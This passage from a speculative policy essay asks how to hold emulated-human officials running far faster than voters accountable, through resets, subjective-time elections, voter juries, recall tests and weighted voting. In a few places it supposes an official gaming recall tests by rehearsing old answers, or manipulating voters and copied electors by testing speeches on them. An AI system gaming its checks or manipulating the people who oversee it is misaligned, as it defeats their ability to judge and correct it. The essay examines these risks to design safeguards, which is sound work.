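Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party so that they won't remember it. Towards the end of the party, they could think that they are about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember any of this, or that they will carry on tomorrow without remembering tonight. He predicts that emulations will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

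Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases. A 2009 survey cited by Shulman asked them about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the question covers a person's successors but not copies that share an ancestor.

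What we can learn about resets from the survey is limited, because the person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers everything up to the moment of departure, while a nurse restarted from a saved state remembers none of the ten years that the previous copy lived. Someone could consistently think that the traveller survives but the official doesn't.

Some people who work on preserving brains think identity consists mainly in memories. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites an argument that it may sometimes be permissible to create and delete branches of a person if the memories persist. On that view, deleting an official would be hard to defend, because a reset is meant to erase most of its memories. Storing the ended copy might satisfy the condition, if stored memories count as persisting.

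It also matters how long the copy has lived. Losing an hour of work is easy to think of as forgetting. After ten years, the copy has its own history and friends who would miss it. At the earlier invented rate of 2% a year, it would have lost about 18% of its direct psychological links to its election-day self. The restarted copy would therefore share most of what made the ended one who it was, but it would lack everything the ended copy had become since election day. Most of us would think it a terrible injury to lose ten years of memories, even if we were sure we would survive.

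Even if the official agreed to all this, that consent would mainly show what the nurse believed when she was scanned. One respondent in the biostasis survey argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving that way would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. It would do so even if the belief were false. Requiring consent would also exclude candidates who think that a reset is death, and if many voters agreed with them, parliament would be unrepresentative on this question from the start.

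*AGI and Lock-in* describes frequent resets as one of several methods that "would have severe ethical problems if applied to human minds", and an emulation reproduces a human mind. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that even a conscious emulation need not be identical to the person whose brain it copies. But ending a conscious emulation could harm it even if it is not the same person as the original.

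A parliament could avoid most of the harm by retiring old copies to a slow speed instead of deleting them, though this would cost more. Hanson expects most slow emulations, which are cheap to run, to be retirees. By the end of the term, 40 retired officials running at a tenth of human speed would use 4% as much computing power as the official still in office at a speed-up of 100, although each would need its own memory. The retired officials could also tell voters what they thought of the copies that replaced them.

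## Re-election counted in subjective time

The main remedy besides resets is to keep the same official but hold an election every four *subjective* years of its life, rather than on the usual calendar. An official running 100 times faster than a human would face the voters about every two weeks, and would experience as much time between elections as a human politician does.

How often voters need to vote depends partly on whether an official's mandate still holds after a century or two of subjective time.

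### Whose mandate it is

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which nobody can revoke without his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse consent even if he asks for it. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

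Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and the older one can't release her from it. Normally someone of sound mind can cancel an earlier request. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. She has grounds to refuse only if she regards her middle-aged husband as, in some sense, a different person from the one she promised.

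On election day, the nurse could similarly sign a letter of resignation that takes effect if her emulation ever votes to close the hospital, and leave it with an electoral office. Suppose that two hundred subjective years later, the emulation asks the office to tear up the letter because a better hospital has opened nearby. The office should agree if it thinks the emulation resembles the general, and refuse if it thinks the emulation resembles the middle-aged husband.

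In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) thinks the story conflicts with Parfit's own theory. On that theory, one self can't bind another by a promise, yet the young man gives away land that his older self would have owned. The wife will also have changed in 20 years, so her promise may have lapsed. Even if neither of them has become a completely new self, she keeps only some of her obligation and he keeps only some of his right to release her. Beck adds that if the young husband really has ceased to exist, she is his widow, and only his wife has a say under the document. He concludes that nobody who accepts Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

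Beck's first objection applies to the nurse's letter and all her campaign promises, because the official 300 years later never made them. His point about the wife matters less here, since the voters change much more slowly than the official. At the invented rate of 2% a year used earlier, voters keep 92% of their links to their election-day selves over a four-year term, while an official running 100 times faster keeps about 0.03% and may no longer be the person they elected.

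Parfit thinks commitments plausibly weaken as psychological connectedness weakens. If a mandate weakens in the same way, then at the invented rate it would lose half its strength after about 34 subjective years, which is 125 calendar days at a speed-up of 100. Voters who accept this have a good reason to schedule elections by the official's subjective time.

But blame would fade along with the mandate. Parfit describes a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20, and suggests that he may no longer deserve punishment. An official could make the same argument about a corrupt contract it signed 200 subjective years ago, even though only two years had passed for the district and residents might still be paying for it. Parfit admits that people can talk about their past selves insincerely, and says that if a man claims only his past self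 robbed the bank this morning, we can reply that it was him.

On the opposite view, an office-holder remains responsible throughout. Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people's later stages responsible for what their earlier stages did. Some philosophers influenced by Kant argue that even if Parfit is right about what persons are, we have practical reasons to set his theory aside when we decide what to do. For example, an official negotiating a treaty for 50 subjective years has to regard the official who eventually signs it as itself. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Jonny Anomaly, 2008) argues that these replies to Parfit fail.

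Political obligations may not depend on personal identity. A new minister takes over the department's debts and contracts even though a different person signed them. Similarly, an emulated official could owe the district whatever the holder of the seat owed it 200 subjective years earlier, whether or not they are the same person.

Voters can also remove an official without deciding whether it deserves blame. Parfit argues that what a convict deserves depends on his links to the person who committed the crime, while whether we should detain him to prevent more crimes depends on what he is like now. Voting someone out is closer to the second decision, because voters are choosing who will hold power next.

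The prospect of facing voters deters only officials who care what happens to their later selves. On Parfit's view, an official could rationally care less about the self that would face the voters in 390 subjective years. An election four subjective years away would be much harder to dismiss.

### The timetable

| Speed-up | Time between votes | Votes in four calendar years | Subjective length of a 30-day campaign |
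| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 146 days | 10 | 10 months |
| 100 | 15 days | 100 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 35 hours | 1,000 | 82 years |

In *Reimagining Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) asks whether terms of ten years would be better for some American federal posts and terms of ten days for others. He was thinking about human officials, but ten days is about right for an emulation at a speed-up of 100 if voters want it to serve a little under three subjective years.

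The campaign is harder to fit in. At a speed-up of 100, a 30-day campaign would take twice as long as the term. At a speed-up of 1,000, 15 hours of voting would last 1.7 subjective years, nearly half the term. An operator could store the official during each campaign, but at a speed-up of 100 the official would then be switched off two-thirds of the time.

Voters' time is limited too. If a voter spends an hour thinking about each election, one seat takes 2.5 hours a year at a speed-up of 10, 25 hours at 100, and 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, at 1,000. Most people would stop voting long before that, and those who continued would probably be party members and people with a grievance.

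### What voters can judge in a fortnight

Even voters with unlimited patience would often have nothing to judge except the official's votes in parliament. If an official at a speed-up of 100 cut a hospital's budget and waiting times got worse a year later, voters would have held 25 elections before they noticed. If the official approved a sea wall that took two calendar years to build, it would have to defend the cost at 50 elections before the wall was finished. An official that wanted to keep its seat would have a strong reason to avoid such projects and favour measures that show results within two calendar weeks.

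Frequent votes are also noisy. Suppose 55% of the district supports the official, and chance events such as bad weather or a minor scandal typically move each result by 5 points. The official would lose about one vote in six, so on average it would hold the seat for three months, or 25 subjective years, even if it never drifted. If the swings lasted for months, the official would usually keep the seat longer, but then most elections would just repeat the previous result.

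Drift between two elections would be very hard to see. With the invented numbers used earlier, an official moves about half a point in the common direction during a term of four subjective years, and 40 points over 100 such terms, which take about four calendar years. Voters might approve every small step if they compare the official with the version they re-elected a fortnight ago. They would be more likely to notice the drift if they compared the official with their own opinions, which would have changed little in those four calendar years.

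### Juries of voters

If whole electorates can't vote this often, a random sample might be able to. Hanson lists random juries of voters among the institutions that emulations may adopt. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a human version, the "enfranchisement lottery", in which only a randomly chosen group votes, after receiving detailed and unbiased information. It is meant to address the problem that most people have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election.

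Juries would divide the work among many voters. If a district has 70,000 voters and a jury of 300 decides every 15 days whether the official stays, each voter would serve about once every nine years. At a speed-up of 1,000, each would serve roughly every 11 months.

A sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a simple majority is a poor rule. An official with 52% support would lose about one jury vote in four. If removal required 60% of the jury, that official would almost never lose, while one with 30% support would almost certainly lose the first vote. An official with 45% support would usually survive a single vote but would have roughly a 70% chance of losing at least once in a year.

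The jurors would also need time to learn about the official's record. Schneier, in *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), describes panels of a few hundred citizens who spend a few weeks with experts before deciding a question. If a jury took three weeks and the official kept running at a speed-up of 100, the official would be almost six subjective years older at the verdict than when the jury began. Storing the official for the three weeks would solve that, but would leave it switched off for about 60% of the time. A jury that finished in a weekend would reduce that to about an eighth.

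A weekend may not be enough time for the jurors. In a law review article, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that trial juries generally do better than voters because jurors know their votes are likely to matter. But he also finds that ignorance and bias harm their decisions in unusually complex cases, such as those involving scientific evidence. Four years of fisheries law would be a complex case, and whoever wrote the jurors' summary would have a lot of influence.

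*Election by Jury*, a proposal for human elections, argues that secret ballots and juries of 200 to 400 people would make bribery too expensive and risky. It doesn't consider an official who has time to persuade each juror individually. An emulation running at 100 times human speed could spend a full subjective day studying each of 300 jurors and finish in three calendar days. Organizers would therefore have to keep the jurors' names secret until the jury met.

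### Recall when the official has changed

The district could vote only when something seemed wrong, rather than on a schedule. Once every subjective year, testers could put the same questions to the official and to a fresh copy of its saved state, and call an election if the answers differed by more than a set amount.

A test repeated this often would have to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly raised the alarm 1% of the time, an official at a speed-up of 100 would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a four-year term. The testers couldn't tell from the answers whether the official had drifted or learned, so a failed test should lead to a vote rather than automatic removal.

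The official could learn to pass tests by reading its old speeches and practising the answers it would have given on election day. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, which would make better tests possible. But he also expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and be especially loyal, so a staged bribe would show the official at its best. Testers might learn more from ordinary choices, such as whose calls the official returns first.

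Voters could also withdraw their support themselves. Under *liquid democracy*, described in Schneier's workshop post, everyone can cast their vote personally or assign it to a proxy. There are no set elections, and anyone can reassign their proxy at any time. An emulated official serving as a proxy would gradually lose voting power as people left it, and could see this happening.

Many voters would forget to review their assignments. Few users of Habermolt, the website where agents debate for absent people, ever corrected what their agent had said. An official could keep thousands of votes because their owners hadn't thought about them for three years, which would be 300 years for the official. If each assignment lapsed after four of the official's subjective years unless the voter renewed it, inattention would no longer help the official, but voters would again have to decide every 15 days.

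### Slowing the official and limiting its years

The simplest way to make elections less frequent is to run the official less. Suppose it runs at a speed-up of 100 for one hour a day and the operator stores it for the other 23. Its average speed-up is then about 4.2, so a four-year calendar term lasts about 17 subjective years, and an election every four subjective years falls about once a calendar year. The official still does about four subjective days of work each calendar day, so it could read far more than a human member of parliament.

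An official that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage, though. An emulated lobbyist that ran at the same speed all day would have 24 days to prepare for every day the official had. Parliament could slow down all its members together, but it would have much less control over lobbyists, foreign governments and companies.

Somebody would also have to check how fast the official runs. Hanson notes that emulations could change speed by changing hardware, so inspectors would need access to any machine the official might be running on. Exceptions would also be tempting, especially in emergencies. If the official ran all day during a month-long emergency, it would live through more than eight subjective years, half the number allowed for the whole term.

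A limit on total subjective years would cap the damage from drift without requiring anyone to measure it. With a limit of 40 years, an official running continuously at a speed-up of 100 would have to leave after 146 days, and the seat would need ten officials in four calendar years. Voters would have to find and assess candidates for each vacancy, and unelected advisers would gain influence, as state agencies did under American term limits.

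The limit could be hard to define for someone who can be copied. If it applied to each running copy separately, the nurse could serve 40 years, leave, and have a fresh copy from her saved state take over, which would have the same effect as a reset. If it applied to all her copies together, two copies working side by side would reach the limit in 20 years. Opponents could then force the nurse out of office by persuading her to make too many short-lived helpers.

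### Electors who keep pace

Voters could instead send emulations of themselves to keep up with the official. Suppose 500 residents have their brains copied, and the copies run at the official's speed and vote every four subjective years. At 100 times human speed, they would need as much computing power as 50,000 emulations at human speed. That is a lot for one seat, but the emulated voters would have time to read the official's record and question the official at length.

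They would also live through 400 subjective years in each calendar term. A tide in the real harbour would seem to them to take more than seven weeks to rise and fall. They couldn't work on the boats at that speed, so they would have to live in a virtual version of the district. Over time they might become as remote from the trawler crews as the official was.

In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted*, one commenter predicted "massive, swift value drift" in emulations unless something prevented it. Another thought that old emulations would either keep their values or go mad. If the first commenter is right, 500 electors might not help much. They would follow the same debates as the official, so they might drift along with it and keep re-electing it with large majorities. Residents at human speed would see an official winning every election.

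Fresh copies would avoid this. The operator could start the 500 electors from their saved states for one subjective week before each vote, which would cut the average computing load to about 240 emulations running at human speed. After a short briefing, these electors would judge the official as the residents would have on election day. The living residents could still disagree with the votes cast in their names. A trawlerman whose electors had voted for the official 60 times in two and a half years might reasonably object that he had never been consulted.

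*Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods* (2016), a LessWrong contributor's list of ways an emulation could organize its own copies, includes giving a copy that runs twice as fast twice as many votes. The aim was accurate prediction, and one reply suggested giving more weight to copies that had predicted accurately before. A district could do the same with its electors by occasionally asking the living residents the same questions and giving more weight to electors who had correctly predicted their originals' answers. But even with monthly surveys, the electors would go eight subjective years between one survey and the next.

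### Counting votes among emulations

If some constituents are emulations too, the district has to decide how many votes they get. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote "works badly". Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, although it would require intrusive monitoring.

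One advantage of weighting votes by speed is that people could not get more votes by copying themselves than by using the same computing power to run faster. Running 100 copies at human speed takes about as much computing power as running one copy 100 times faster, and both would have 100 votes. Monitoring people's speeds would have to be intrusive, because they could rent faster hardware for polling day and slow down again afterwards.

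In the post that opened *Ideas wanted*, someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, asked which features of democracy could survive among emulations. One commenter asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, because it would live under the winner for 40 subjective years. Another replied that if people can buy speed, this roughly means more power for the rich. The first commenter agreed, but expected that there would be cheaper ways to turn money into political influence.

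A commenter gave a different argument for the rule. They saw elections as a way to detect shifts in power without a fight, since the results show how many fighters each party would have in a civil war. On that view, votes should roughly follow power, and a group of fast emulations could probably do more in a week than the same number of humans.

Speed-weighted voting would be very bad for human constituents. In a district with 70,000 human voters, 700 emulations running at 100 times human speed would have half the votes. The rule also wouldn't solve the problem of long terms. An emulation running at ten times human speed would have ten votes, but with elections every four calendar years, it would still wait 40 subjective years between them.

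Commenters on *Ideas wanted* had other ways to stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves:

- Someone who makes a copy could split their voting power with it, so the total never changes. If the nurse has 10,000 copies, each one has a ten-thousandth of a vote.
- New copies could wait a while before they can vote, as children do. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. A critic replied that emulations could be designed not to diverge, so waiting might not make them independent voters.
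- Copies could get votes only once they had diverged by some percentage. One commenter thought this would be too easy to hack, and a recall test based on divergence would have the same problem.

One contributor proposed replacing the elected official with a manufactured representative, to which each citizen would contribute some memories, such as living in poverty or losing a child. The builders would merge duplicates so that people couldn't gain influence by copying themselves. Citizens could send new memories every year, which would help a fast official keep its knowledge of their lives current. But memories don't guarantee loyalty, and the builders would decide how to weigh one person's experience against another's. If Hanson is right that engineers will manage only limited tweaks to emulated brains, nobody could build this representative.

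### The incumbent's thinking time

Whoever votes, and however often, a fast official has far longer than the voters to prepare for each exchange with them.

| Calendar time before the next question | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |

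Suppose a resident asks about the hospital at a public meeting and comes back a week later with a follow-up. An emulated official running 100 times faster than a human has had almost two years to think about what she might ask. It could have commissioned research, tried out hundreds of answers on copies of itself, and learned which phrases make people from her street angry. A human challenger would have had a week to prepare, while also working and looking after a family.

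The resident might benefit, because two years of thought could produce a better hospital policy. But she would find it hard to tell a good answer from a well-rehearsed one. The official would also leave her 100 times as much of a record to check as a human member would.

Emulated electors would be even more exposed to manipulation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use any attack that succeeds against every other copy. An official that got hold of the electors' files could test a speech on them thousands of times before giving it. So the electoral office would have to guard those files at least as carefully as the ballots.

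Bostrom and Shulman suggest protecting humans from extremely persuasive AI with special interfaces or "guardian" AIs that stand between them and the system. For example, election rules could similarly require the official to answer voters only in writing, through an office that removed personal appeals and attached the opponents' replies. Debates could take place at human speed, and the operator could pause the official for the week before so that it couldn't prepare while its rivals slept.

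None of this would erase the official's preparation. After 100 subjective years in office, it would know the subject and the voters' usual questions better than any human challenger could. An emulated challenger could run at the same speed before the campaign, but that would require money and hardware. A challenger that spent a subjective century preparing might drift as far as the incumbent had.

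### Standing against one's earlier self

At every election, the law could add a challenger to the ballot, a copy of the official saved on the day voters first chose it. The copy would already know the district and cost almost nothing to store.

This would be a cleaner comparison than most elections offer. Rival candidates usually differ in party, background and personality, but the two nurses would differ only in what had happened to one of them since election day. If residents preferred the younger nurse, they would be rejecting how the older one had changed in office. That might be a mistake if she had changed by learning, but she would have the whole campaign to explain what she had learned.

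The incumbent would have an advantage because it would remember having been the challenger, at least in outline, and could look up the rest. It would know which arguments used to persuade her and which fears would make her hesitate. She would know what it had become only from her briefing. If they met in private, it might talk her into withdrawing, so the law would have to keep them apart except in public debates.

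She might also not want to run. Hanson expects clans of copies to stay united by discouraging their members from arguing or competing with one another. If thousands of other copies relied on the nurse's reputation to get work, they might press her not to campaign on how badly a copy of the nurse can turn out.

The ballot would need to avoid splitting the vote between the two nurses. If 60% of the district wants one of the nurses but splits evenly between them, the other candidate wins with 40%. Voters could instead answer two questions, first whether they want the older or the younger nurse, and then whether they want that nurse or the other candidate.

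If the younger nurse won, the district would in effect reset its official, but at a time the voters chose. Unlike a scheduled reset, the contest would let an official who had changed for the better win and keep what she had learned. The younger nurse would start ageing as soon as she took the seat, and at the next election she would have to run against the same saved state after four subjective years of her own.
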